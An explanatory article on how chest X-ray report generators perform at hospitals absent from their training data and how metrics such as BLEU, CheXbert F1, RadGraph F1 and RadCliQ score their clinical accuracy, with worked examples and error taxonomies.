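# How well radiology report generators work at hospitals they were not trained on, and how their clinical accuracy is checked

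## What is a report generator, and when is a hospital unseen?

A radiology report generator is an AI model that writes the text a radiologist would write about a chest X-ray. Chest X-rays are the most common imaging examination in the world, and many health systems have too few people to read them. *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015. Researchers have trained most generators on a few public collections of X-rays and reports, mainly one from a single hospital in Boston. A hospital in Indiana or Alicante has different patients, and its radiologists write reports differently, so a model that does well in Boston may not do well there. The same review lists weak generalisation across institutions among the field's main open problems.

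### From X-ray to text

The basic unit is the study, which is one X-ray examination of one patient, with one or more images and one report. The report has two main parts, the findings and the impression. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the findings as setting out the important aspects of the image in ordinary language, and the impression as a short summary of the most relevant ones. Radiologists often add an indication (the reason for the examination, such as chest pain) and a comparison line that names any earlier X-ray they consulted. For a normal study, meaning one with no reportable abnormality, the whole impression may be "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process."

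A generator has two main components. An image encoder, which is a neural network, turns the pixels into lists of numbers. A text decoder, nowadays often a large language model, then writes the report one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the encoded image and on the tokens already written. Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026), in *CliQ-RRG*, give a recent example. Their encoder processes the current X-ray and any earlier ones, and an attention step merges the two. A classifier then guesses, for each of 13 disease categories, whether the report should call it present, absent or uncertain, or leave it out. The decoder writes a draft from all this. (A further stage, peculiar to their system, turns the draft into yes-or-no questions and answers.)

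Training consists of imitation. Leaving out some extra inputs, the decoder's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{l} \log p(R_t \mid R_{<t}, V)$$

where $R_t$ is the $t$-th token of the radiologist's report, $R_{<t}$ is everything before it, $l$ is the report's length and $V$ is the encoded image. The loss falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the word the radiologist actually wrote next. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a clinical fact from a turn of phrase. Writing "left" for "right" can cost the model no more than choosing an unusual synonym. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, argue that models trained this way inherit the phrasing of their training hospitals and often degrade elsewhere. Their own model, UniRG-CXR, adds a second kind of training to counter this.

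### The datasets

MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients, all of whom visited the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2016. Patients average about 3.5 studies each, so many have earlier X-rays on file. Researchers who want the reports must complete a training course and sign an agreement not to share the data.

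IU X-ray, also known as Open-I, is much smaller and has no such barrier. Demner-Fushman, Kohli and colleagues (2015), in *Preparing a collection of radiology examinations for distribution and retrieval*, gathered 3,996 reports and 8,121 images from the Indiana Network for Patient Care. The commonly used version has 3,955 reports and 7,470 images. Their software removed identifying details so aggressively that a few findings became uninterpretable, and "XXXX" replaces the removed words. Papers also divide the collection differently, so two results reported on IU X-ray may come from different test patients. *Improving Chest X-Ray Report Generation by Leveraging Warm Starting* (2022) uses a widely copied split of 2,955 reports into 2,069 for training, 296 for validation and 590 for testing, while *CWCD* (2026) tests on a random 20% of the data.

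In *CheXpert Plus*, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) released 223,228 images and 187,711 reports from Stanford. Almost every report has an impression, but only 47,328, about a quarter, have a findings section, so a model that learned to write findings from this collection learned only from those reports.

The name ReXGradient refers to two datasets, both supplied by the company Gradient Health. The public one, ReXGradient-160K, contains 160,000 studies from 79 sites in three US health systems (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025, *ReXGradient-160K*), although *ReXVQA* (2025), which builds on it, reports four systems. The private one is a test set of 10,000 studies from 67 US sites. The public leaderboard ReXrank (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *ReXrank*) compares generators on this private set and on MIMIC-CXR, IU X-ray and CheXpert Plus.

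The last collection, PadChest-GR, has 4,555 studies of adults from one hospital near Alicante in Spain. Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to split the Spanish reports into single-finding sentences and translate them into English. Then 14 radiologists checked the abnormal studies and drew boxes around the findings. A generator tested on this collection in English is therefore compared with translated reports.

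A model that always writes a normal report will be right on every normal study, so the share of normal studies matters a good deal. IU X-ray has fewer of them than its use as an easy test might suggest. Its curators had two people annotate every report, and they marked 2,314 of 3,955 as abnormal (Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*). That leaves 41% normal, and *RTEX* (2020) gives 39% for its own subset. The normal share appears to be higher in the test split. *ICON* (2024) counts 318 reports labelled "No Finding" in its test split, which would be 54% of the customary 590, compared with 36% of the training split.

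The abnormal studies from Indiana also tend to be mild, so IU X-ray is better described as having few seriously ill patients than as largely normal. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in 3.7% of the Indiana images, compared with 46.1% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York.

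About 33% of MIMIC-CXR reports are usually counted as normal, because labelling programs gave them the label "No Finding". When a radiologist checked 687 reports, only 38% of those with that label were truly normal, but the sample was deliberately rich in disease and included just 30 normal reports. If the same error rates applied to the whole collection, the number of abnormal reports labelled normal would roughly match the number of normal reports missed, so a third is probably about right. A second count by Johnson and colleagues, which apparently treats devices such as pacemakers as findings, leaves 23.5% of training studies and only 10.9% of test studies without a finding. Disease is therefore more common in the test split than in the training split, while the reverse seems to be true in IU X-ray.

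| Dataset | Origin | Studies | Normal studies | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | One Boston hospital | 227,835 | 33% overall; 11% of the test split on a stricter count | Programs that label report text |
| IU X-ray | Indiana hospital network | 3,955 | 41% overall; about 54% of the usual test split | Human annotators overall; report labels for the test split |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford | 187,711 | 10% (of images) | Program that labels report text |
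| ReXGradient-160K | 79 US sites | 160,000 | No published figure | None |
| PadChest-GR | One Spanish hospital | 4,555 | 32% | Radiologists' labels; curators fixed the share to match the parent dataset |

### What changes with the hospital

A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the test data. Several shifts usually occur together between hospitals, and distinguishing them is useful because they reduce a generator's performance in different ways.

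Patients and their diseases differ between hospitals. Support devices such as tubes, lines and pacemakers appear in 52% of images in CheXpert Plus, which comes from Stanford. *ICON* counts them in 125 reports, around 4%, in IU X-ray, which comes from Indiana. A generator trained on the Stanford data may therefore mention tubes too often when it reports on the Indiana images.

Hospitals also differ in their equipment and in the views they take. In a PA view, the beam passes from back to front, normally with the patient standing. In an AP view, it passes from front to back, often with the patient in bed, and the heart looks larger than it is. *LaB-RAG* (2024) selected one image for each study with a findings section, choosing a PA view where one existed, but the selected images were still AP for 50% of MIMIC-CXR studies and 82% of CheXpert Plus studies. A model that doesn't correctly account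 for the view could report an enlarged heart where there is none.

Reporting style can also change even when the patients do not. Among the PadChest-GR reports that mention anything absent, 84% contain a single such sentence, typically equivalent to "no other significant findings". American radiologists often list the absences one by one (no pneumothorax, no effusion, normal heart size). A generator that imitates this style will produce several true sentences with no counterpart in the Spanish report. Style also varies within the United States. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a substantial portion of ReXGradient consists of structured reports with additional sections.

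Finally, hospitals differ in what information their radiologists have that the model lacks. IU X-ray has one report per patient, so it offers no earlier X-ray to compare with. Yet one of its reports describes "Stable blunting" at the edge of the left lung, a judgement that requires an earlier image or report. A generator that wrote "stable" here would be making a claim its input could not support, even if the claim happened to be true. The background information given to a model can also be wrong. MAIRA-2, a Microsoft generator, accepts a line about how the X-ray was taken. On ReXrank, Zhang and colleagues told it that the view was PA for every study with only a frontal image, which will often have been false for Stanford's X-rays.

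A classic 2018 study, which predates today's generators, showed that such differences can mislead a model. Zech and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). A classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new patients from those two systems but 0.815 in Indiana. Part of the explanation was that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861 without examining any lungs. A network also correctly identified the hospital system for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's.

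To test the idea directly, the researchers built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rates at the two sites. When the rates were equal, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on test data from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score on the training hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not. The Indiana evidence is limited, since only 39 of the images showed pneumonia and the classifiers trained on a single system showed no significant drop there. The experiment also did not involve report writing. But a model can learn the same shortcut when its training data come from recognisable hospitals with unequal disease rates, and developers now train report generators on such data.

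### What "unseen" has to mean

A hospital is strictly unseen if none of its images or reports were used at any stage of a model's development: pretraining the language model or image encoder, later training on X-rays, or choosing settings. A zero-shot test uses a dataset or hospital from which the model received no training data. Published tests vary widely in how closely they meet the strict standard.

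The weakest kind of test uses a held-out split. MIMIC-CXR's test patients do not appear in its training set, but they visited the same hospital, where radiologists wrote their reports with the same templates. Such a test shows that the model has not merely memorised patients, but its results can easily be mistaken for evidence of generalisation. For example, Liu and colleagues trained the main version of UniRG-CXR on the training portions of MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, ReXGradient-160K and IU X-ray, so its ReXrank scores come from sources it was trained on. They also trained a version without IU X-ray, and only that version's results on IU X-ray can count as zero-shot.

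Whether ReXGradient's private test set counts as unseen also depends on the model's training data. For a model trained only in Boston, it is a test across dozens of new sites, but for one trained on ReXGradient-160K, it is closer to a held-out split. It is also unclear from the published counts whether the public and private parts share patients. Zhang and colleagues count 109,487 patients in the public part, and *ReXVQA* gives 109,722 for both parts together. By these counts, at most 235 of the private set's 7,004 patients are not in the public part, though one of the counts may be wrong.

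Leaving a whole dataset out of training is a better test, but only if the same X-rays are not also in the training data under another name, as they often are. For example, the Med-Image-Reports collection in *Step-CoT* (2026) combines material from Open-I, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. *CXR-LLaVA*, another generator, was trained on 86,438 PadChest images, so PadChest-GR, which reuses PadChest images, would not be a clean zero-shot test for it, even though its training list does not mention PadChest-GR. CheXagent, one of the ReXrank models, was trained on 28 public datasets, so anyone testing it on a public collection has to check all 28 for overlap. The strongest test uses data from a hospital that has contributed to none of these collections, which in practice usually means private data.

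Pretraining is the hardest stage to check. Few teams build a generator from scratch. UniRG-CXR, for example, starts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a general model for images and text. Developers train such base models on enormous amounts of material, much of it from the web, which could easily include IU X-ray. Anyone can download that dataset, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, displays its report texts on an open page. MIMIC-CXR's data agreement makes its inclusion less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a base model was trained on the Indiana reports, Indiana is not unseen, even if IU X-ray is left out of the later training.

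This can matter even if the model hasn't memorised which report belongs to which image. *RTEX* points out that normal exams of many different patients in IU X-ray can have identical reports, so a model that has learned a few stock paragraphs can already produce much of the expected wording. Nobody seems to have measured how much this raises generators' scores, and the effect could be negligible.

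A zero-shot test should establish clinical consistency, which means that reports agree with what is true of the patient's image from one dataset to another. Most tests instead compare the generated report with the radiologist's own, called the reference report, and the two standards can give different results. Chambon and colleagues checked programs that extract 14 labels from Stanford reports, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses. The best program scored 0.93 against radiologists who had read the reports, but the best score against radiologists who had seen only the images was 0.44. The second comparison covered just 154 studies, and some of the gap must come from ordinary disagreement between readers. Still, a generated report could match the reference report word for word and a panel of radiologists looking at the same X-ray might not agree with it.

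## How is a generated report scored against a radiologist's?

Most published results for report generators are similarity scores, which a program computes from the generated report and the reference report without using the X-ray. Some scores compare the words, others a fixed list of labels, and others the clinical terms and how they relate. (GREEN, FineRadScore and CheXprompt work differently, by having a language model list the mistakes.)

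An example shows how much the choice matters. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. Suppose the reference report and two generated reports read as follows:

- **Reference:** Small left pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax.
- **Candidate A:** Minor fluid in the left pleural space. Cardiac silhouette not enlarged. Pneumothorax absent.
- **Candidate B:** No pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax.

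Candidate A agrees with the reference on every point, while candidate B denies the only abnormality. A useful score should put A first.

Nearly all the scores build on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the candidate's items that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's items that also appear in the candidate. The items may be words, labels or clinical terms. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low unless both are reasonably high:

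$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ (true positives) is the number of items in both reports, $FP$ (false positives) is the number only in the candidate, and $FN$ (false negatives) is the number only in the reference.

### Shared words

BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures precision over n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. ReXrank uses BLEU-2, which combines single words and pairs:

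$$\text{BLEU-2} = \min\left(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \times \sqrt{p_1\, p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the precisions for single words and pairs, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the candidate and the reference. The first factor lowers the score of candidates that are shorter than the reference. Without it, a generator could do well by writing only the few words it was sure of.

Candidate B has eight words, and seven of them match the reference if punctuation and capitals are ignored. The other is a second "no", which doesn't count because the reference contains "no" only once. Six of B's seven pairs of adjacent words also match. B is one word shorter than the reference, so its score is multiplied by a length factor of 0.88, giving a BLEU-2 of $0.88 \times \sqrt{7/8 \times 6/7} = 0.76$. Candidate A shares only "left", "pleural" and "pneumothorax" out of 13 words, and one pair out of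 12, so its BLEU-2 is 0.14. Its BLEU-4 would be zero, because BLEU-4 also requires matching runs of three and four words and A has none.

ROUGE places more emphasis on recall. The common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both reports in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes F1 from its length. The sequence has seven words for B and three for A, so B scores 0.82 and A scores 0.27. Both word-overlap scores are therefore much higher for B, the report that misses the effusion.

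BERTScore is an attempt to give credit for different wording. A language model turns every word (or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words with similar uses get similar embeddings, and the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are. For a candidate with embeddings $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and a reference with embeddings $r_1, \dots, r_n$,

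$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(c_i, r_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \cos(c_i, r_j)$$

and BERTScore is normally the F1 of $P$ and $R$. "Fluid" in candidate A can now match "effusion", and "cardiac" can match "heart", so A should do much better than it did on BLEU. But B still repeats almost the entire reference, and the single word "no" has only a limited effect on the average. B would probably stay ahead. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (2026), a review, warns that BERTScore can reward plausible but incorrect statements for this reason, and recommends it only as a supplement.

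BERTScores from different papers may also not be comparable, because researchers have used different language models, taken the embeddings from different layers, and sometimes rescaled the result against a baseline (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RadEval*).

### Fourteen labels

CheXbert is a neural network that assigns 14 labels to a report. Thirteen cover common observations, such as pleural effusion, pneumothorax, an enlarged heart, fractures and support devices, and the last is "No Finding". CheXbert F1 compares the generated report's labels with the reference report's. Usually only labels marked as present count, so a report that says "No pneumothorax" is scored the same as one that doesn't mention pneumothorax.

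In the example, the reference has one positive label, pleural effusion. If CheXbert labels the reports correctly, candidate A has the same label, so its F1 is 1. Candidate B has "No Finding" instead, which makes one false positive and one false negative, so its F1 is 0. The label score correctly ranks A above B, the reverse of the BLEU and ROUGE ranking.

Over a whole test set, there are two ways to combine the labels. The micro average adds up the counts for all labels and computes one F1 from the totals. The macro average computes F1 for each label and then takes the mean. Imagine a generator with these results on three labels:

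| Label | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Pleural effusion | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.40 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |
| All labels added up (micro) | 95 | 15 | 23 | 0.83 |
| Mean of the three F1 values (macro) | | | | 0.52 |

This generator misses five of six pneumothoraces, yet its micro F1 is 0.83, because support devices account for most of the positive labels.

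The difference matters a good deal when a generator moves to another hospital. Suppose the new hospital has a tenth as many support devices, and the generator does exactly as well on each label as before. The counts in the first row become 9, 1 and 1. Macro F1 remains 0.52, but micro F1 falls to 0.58. Devices are far rarer in IU X-ray than in Stanford's CheXpert Plus, so the mix of findings alone could explain some of any change in micro F1 between the two.

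Rare labels make macro F1 unstable. If the generator in the table had found one more pneumothorax, its macro F1 would have risen from 0.52 to 0.58. With 14 labels a single report matters less, but a small test set may contain only a handful of cases of some conditions. If a label never occurs in either set of reports, its F1 is undefined, and macro F1 depends on whether the researchers count it as 0, count it as 1 or leave it out.

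*Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (2026) notes that papers also differ in which labelling program they use and how many labels they count. Many report F1-5, which covers only atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), oedema and pleural effusion. A "CheXbert F1 of 0.55" given without further detail could therefore be any of at least four different measures. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026) computed micro and macro averages for both 14 and 5 findings. It also used a second labelling program, because CheXbert's performance had varied on the study's own data.

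SembScore also compares reports using CheXbert, but sources disagree on how. Zhang and colleagues, who run ReXrank, define it as the cosine similarity between two lists of 14 label indicators, which would give candidate A a score of 1 and candidate B a score of 0. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, describe it as the cosine similarity between CheXbert's internal embeddings of the two reports. The score's other name, "s_emb", suggests that the second description is correct. If so, B would get partial credit, since the embeddings can also reflect information outside the 14 labels.

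The label scores have an obvious weakness, which a third candidate brings out:

- **Candidate C:** Large right pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax.

The report's CheXbert F1 is a perfect 1, although both the size and the side are wrong. A doctor who relied on it might try to drain the wrong side of the chest. The labels also leave out many findings. For example, free air under the diaphragm, which can mean a perforated bowel, has no label of its own. SRR-BERT, a newer labelling program in Xu and colleagues' comparison, has 55 labels, so it covers more findings but still doesn't catch a wrong side.

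### Terms and relations

RadGraph F1 keeps more of the detail by comparing graphs of the two reports, which a program called RadGraph produces. The nodes are clinical terms, each with a type, such as anatomy, an observation that is present, or an observation that is absent. The edges are relations between terms. For example, "small" modifies "effusion", and "effusion" is located at "pleural". *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* (2024) describes the calculation. Two nodes match if they have the same text and type, and two edges match if they have the same start, end and relation. A report's score is the average of the F1 for nodes and the F1 for edges.

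Marking up the example by hand gives eight terms and five relations for the reference. Five of candidate B's six terms match. The sixth, "effusion", does not match because it is labelled present in one report and absent in the other, so its relation to "pleural" fails too. B's other two relations match. Its score is the average of 0.71 for terms and 0.50 for relations, or 0.61. Only three of candidate A's nine terms match ("left", "pleural" and "pneumothorax"), and none of its relations do, so it scores 0.18. RadGraph itself might mark a few terms differently, but probably not enough to change the order.

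| Score | A: correct, reworded | B: effusion denied | C: wrong size and side |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| RadGraph F1 (marked up by hand) | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| CheXbert F1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

So a score designed for radiology can still rank a dangerous report above a correct one when the correct one is worded differently from the radiologist's. RadGraph F1 does deduct something for C's errors, but it counts "large" in place of "small" as one mismatched word among many.

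The extraction program also makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026) reports an F1 of about 0.73 to 0.82 for it on unseen reports, and concludes that even a perfectly faithful generated report would score well below 1, though this is true only if its wording differs from the reference's. A word-for-word copy would still score 1, because the program would make the same mistakes in both reports. Extraction errors therefore add to the advantage of copying the reference's style.

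RadGraph F1 also has several versions, which differ in how close a match must be. Xu and colleagues used three of them to score the same findings, generated by CheXagent for CheXpert Plus, and got 27.4, 24.8 and 17.6 out of 100.

RaTEScore was meant to fix the problem with synonyms. As Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, explain, a first program extracts the medical terms from both reports and sorts them into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, and two negated types for abnormalities and diseases that the report rules out. A second program, trained on medical definitions, turns each term into an embedding, so that "lung" and "pulmonary" end up close together. The calculation then takes each candidate term $\hat{e}_j$ and finds the reference term $e_{i^*}$ with the most similar embedding. The similarity of the pair is

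$$\text{sim}(e_{i^*}, \hat{e}_j) = \begin{cases} \cos(f_{i^*}, \hat{f}_j) & \text{if the types are the same} \\ p \cos(f_{i^*}, \hat{f}_j) & \text{if they differ} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ and $\hat{f}$ are the embeddings and $p$ is a penalty. A weighted average over all the candidate's terms gives

$$S(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{\sum_j W_j \,\text{sim}(e_{i^*}, \hat{e}_j)}{\sum_j W_j}$$

The weight $W_j$ depends on the types of the two terms, so agreement about an abnormality can count for more than agreement about something normal. Swapping the reports and repeating the calculation gives a second average. The two averages serve as precision and recall, and RaTEScore is their harmonic mean.

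In the example, "fluid" in candidate A should earn most of the credit for "effusion". Candidate B's "effusion" has the same name as the reference's but the opposite type, so the penalty applies, though B still earns some credit unless $p$ is zero. A contradiction therefore only reduces the credit for a term, whereas a clinician would probably want it to count against the report.

Zhao and colleagues chose the penalty and the weights to fit radiologists' ratings of reports from MIMIC-IV. These reports cover many body parts and nine types of scan, but they come from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-CXR, so it is an open question whether the weights would suit another hospital's reports.

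### RadCliQ

RadCliQ is ReXrank's main score, and it combines several of the others. Its developers first needed to know how many errors radiologists would find in a range of reports, so Yu and colleagues drew 50 studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set. For each one, they searched the training set for the report that scored highest against the reference on BLEU, and did the same for BERTScore, SembScore and RadGraph F1. This gave 200 pairs of reports. Six radiologists then counted the errors in each candidate, separating the clinically significant ones from the rest, under six headings:

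- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison that the reference does make

A linear regression then found the combination of scores that best predicted the radiologists' counts. The first version used only BLEU and RadGraph F1 and explained about 42% of the variation in the number of errors. In May 2023 rajpurkarlab (2023), the developers' code repository, moved to the current version, RadCliQ-v1. Liu and colleagues, who used its weights to train UniRG-CXR, list them as 0.370 for BERTScore, 0.253 for SembScore and 0.377 for RadGraph F1. In outline,

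$$\text{RadCliQ} = a - 0.370\, z_{\text{BERTScore}} - 0.253\, z_{\text{SembScore}} - 0.377\, z_{\text{RadGraph}}$$

where $a$ is a constant and each $z$ is a score after standardisation, which puts the different scores on a common scale. Lower is better, as with a count of errors. BLEU has no weight in this list, although Liu and colleagues and the ReXrank team both describe it as one of the ingredients. About three quarters of the weight falls on BERTScore and RadGraph F1, the two ingredients that tend to favour a copied sentence over a paraphrase.

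Papers usually give the reciprocal, 1/RadCliQ, so that higher is better. ReXrank averages RadCliQ over the dataset and then inverts the average. Inverting exaggerates differences between good scores. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 competition in which the top two models had 1/RadCliQ values of 1.10 and 0.94 on MIMIC-CXR, and 1.92 and 1.46 on IU X-ray. The lead is about three times as large on IU X-ray when measured in 1/RadCliQ, but nearly the same on both datasets when measured in RadCliQ (0.15 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.16 on IU X-ray). Similarly, Liu and colleagues report that UniRG-CXR beat the previous best model by over 50% on IU X-ray, which corresponds to a drop in RadCliQ of a little over a third.

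The data behind RadCliQ are also rather narrow. All the candidate reports were written by radiologists about other Boston patients and chosen because they resembled the reference. Yu and colleagues caution that the collection may not represent generated reports that differ a lot from the reference. A generator is likely to produce such reports at an unfamiliar hospital. The radiologists who evaluated the candidates also saw only the impressions, while generators often write findings.

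### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers usually test a score by checking whether it ranks reports in the same order as radiologists' error counts. Kendall's tau, which measures this agreement, is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The signs below are set so that a positive tau means reports with better scores tend to have fewer errors.

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) compared several scores with the counts of clinically significant errors in the 50 ReXVal studies, separately for each of the four sets of candidate reports. RadGraph F1 reached a tau of 0.41 to 0.64, but RadCliQ-v1 reached only 0.12 to 0.35. The RadCliQ result is odd because its developers fitted it to these same reports and found a tau of about 0.52 for the first version. The most likely explanation is a difference in the code. Baharoon and colleagues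 used the RadEval software, and its developers, Xu and colleagues, say that RadCliQ is hard to replicate.

Agreement is much weaker on reports written by actual generators. Xu and colleagues had radiologists count errors in reports by CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a model from the CheXpert Plus project, using three candidate reports for each of 208 studies from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and ReXGradient. Across all the reports, tau was 0.18 for GREEN and 0.11 for RadCliQ. BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 had no statistically significant relation to the number of clinically significant errors. For CheXbert the relation was slightly negative (−0.07), so reports with higher scores tended to have more errors.

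Some of this weak correlation may come from comparing reports on different patients, since a complicated X-ray leaves more room for mistakes. When Xu and colleagues compared only candidates for the same study, tau rose to 0.16 for BERTScore and 0.15 for BLEU, and both became significant. Word overlap is therefore only weakly useful for choosing between two reports on the same patient.

The results differed by type of error. CheXbert did well on omissions, with a tau of 0.50, which makes sense because a missing finding often removes a label. For false findings, wrong locations and wrong severity, none of the three best scores correlated significantly with the radiologists' counts. These comparisons used fewer studies, so they could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not a strong one.

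Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 small tests, each with a reference and several candidates. Three chest radiologists agreed on the correct order of the candidates. A score passes if it produces that order or, where candidates are equally good, puts them within 0.01 of each other. CheXbert, RaTEScore and RadCliQ each passed eight tests, BERTScore six, RadGraph F1 five, BLEU four and ROUGE-L two. None of the seven passed any of the three tests on location. RaTEScore also failed all three tests on paraphrase, despite its treatment of synonyms, although a tolerance of 0.01 is strict for a score that uses embeddings. The team designed the tests around distinctions that its own new score makes, and that score passed all 30, so the totals do not indicate how often the older scores go wrong on ordinary reports. The failures on location do agree with the evidence from Xu and colleagues.

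The scores measure different things, so they can rank the same models very differently. In the 2025 competition, the generator CXRMate-ED ranked third of 24 on RaTEScore but 17th on SembScore, with both scores computed on the same 10,000 ReXGradient studies. Both are supposed to measure clinical content, so a claim that one generator is more accurate than another needs to hold on more than one score.

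No similarity score can correct an error in the reference. Suppose the patient has the effusion, but the radiologist missed it and wrote candidate B's text. Candidate B would then score perfectly on every measure, and candidate A, the only report that is true of the patient, would get a CheXbert F1 of 0. Fitting a score to the ReXVal radiologists' judgements does not remove the problem, because they also counted errors by comparing reports with the reference. A generator can also raise its BLEU score by making a claim that its input cannot support, such as "stable" in the Indiana report.

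## How are invented and missing findings counted?

A generator that invents a disease can get the same similarity score as one that misses a disease, so radiologists who check generated reports often count errors by type. Many studies use the six types that Yu and colleagues defined for the radiologists in ReXVal.

An invented finding is an abnormality, device or normal state that the report states but the image contradicts. An omission is a finding in the image that the report leaves out. The ReXVal radiologists checked reports against the reference report rather than the image, so their counts only approximate the numbers of invented findings and omissions.

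### The six errors in normal and abnormal studies

The examples below are made up. The abnormal study shows a small left pleural effusion that has grown since the day before.

| Error | Normal study | Abnormal study |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | "Small right pleural effusion" | Adds a pneumothorax to the effusion |
| Omission | No abnormality to omit | Leaves out the effusion, or "No pleural effusion" |
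| Wrong location | No abnormality to misplace | "Small right pleural effusion" |
| Wrong severity | No abnormality to misjudge | "Large left pleural effusion" |
| Comparison not in the reference | "Unchanged from the previous X-ray" | "Heart size unchanged", when the reference compares only the effusion |
| Missing comparison | "Lungs clear", when the reference adds that a pneumothorax has resolved | Gives the effusion but not its growth |

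Errors in reports on normal studies are mostly invented findings, while reports on abnormal studies can contain all six types of error. An average error count therefore means little without the share of normal studies. In *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)*, Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2024) had two radiologists check 100 generated reports from IU X-ray, 80 on abnormal studies and 20 on normal ones. That mix is good for finding errors, but about half the studies in the usual IU X-ray test split are normal, so the average count would probably be lower there.

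The list of error types also varies. Calamida and colleagues added two for uncertainty, because "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can lead to different treatment. Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024), in *ReXamine-Global*, used seven types by separating wrong location from wrong position. The radiologists in *Patient-specific multimodal learning with multi-view contrastive alignment for chest X-ray report generation* used four and did not count comparison errors. Error totals from these studies therefore can't be compared with each other.

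### Which errors matter

*ReEvalMed* (2025) criticises scores built on the six types as too coarse for clinical needs. For example, a missed pneumothorax and a missed old rib fracture each count as one omission. The ReXVal radiologists partly addressed this by counting clinically significant and insignificant errors separately. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes significant errors as those that could change a clinical decision.

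Huang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *FineRadScore*, use a finer scale:

- Emergent errors call for immediate action. Examples are a missed tension pneumothorax (trapped air under pressure) and a badly misplaced breathing tube.
- Urgent errors could harm the patient if nobody acts on them soon, such as a missed pneumonia or an effusion reported in the wrong place.
- Actionable but nonurgent errors matter later, as with a lung nodule that needs follow-up.
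- Errors that are not actionable would not change the patient's care, as with an old rib fracture.

Reviewers are told to take into account that the patients were in intensive care when they rate the severity of a mistake. The same mistake could deserve a different rating in an outpatient clinic, so the ratings may not apply directly to a hospital with healthier patients.

Which errors are counted can matter more than which generator is used. In the 2025 competition, Zhang and colleagues found that 43% of the reports on abnormal studies by MedVersa, a leading generator, had no significant error, but only 12% had no actionable error.

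Radiologists also disagree about how many significant errors a report contains. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the six ReXVal radiologists in pairs and found that their counts for the same report differed by 0.83 on average. The pair that agreed most differed by about 0.5, and the pair that agreed least by almost 1.4. If different radiologists check two generators, a difference of half an error per report could therefore come from the radiologists rather than the generators.

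### Denied or not mentioned

A report can miss an effusion by not mentioning it or by denying it, as candidate B did in the worked example. Denial is probably worse, because a doctor who reads "No pleural effusion" has a reason to stop looking. *ReXErr-v1*, a dataset of MIMIC-CXR reports with deliberately inserted errors, has a separate category for such denials called "False Negation". The six ReXVal error types include no such category, so one reviewer might count a denial as one error and another might count it as two, an omission and an invented normal finding.

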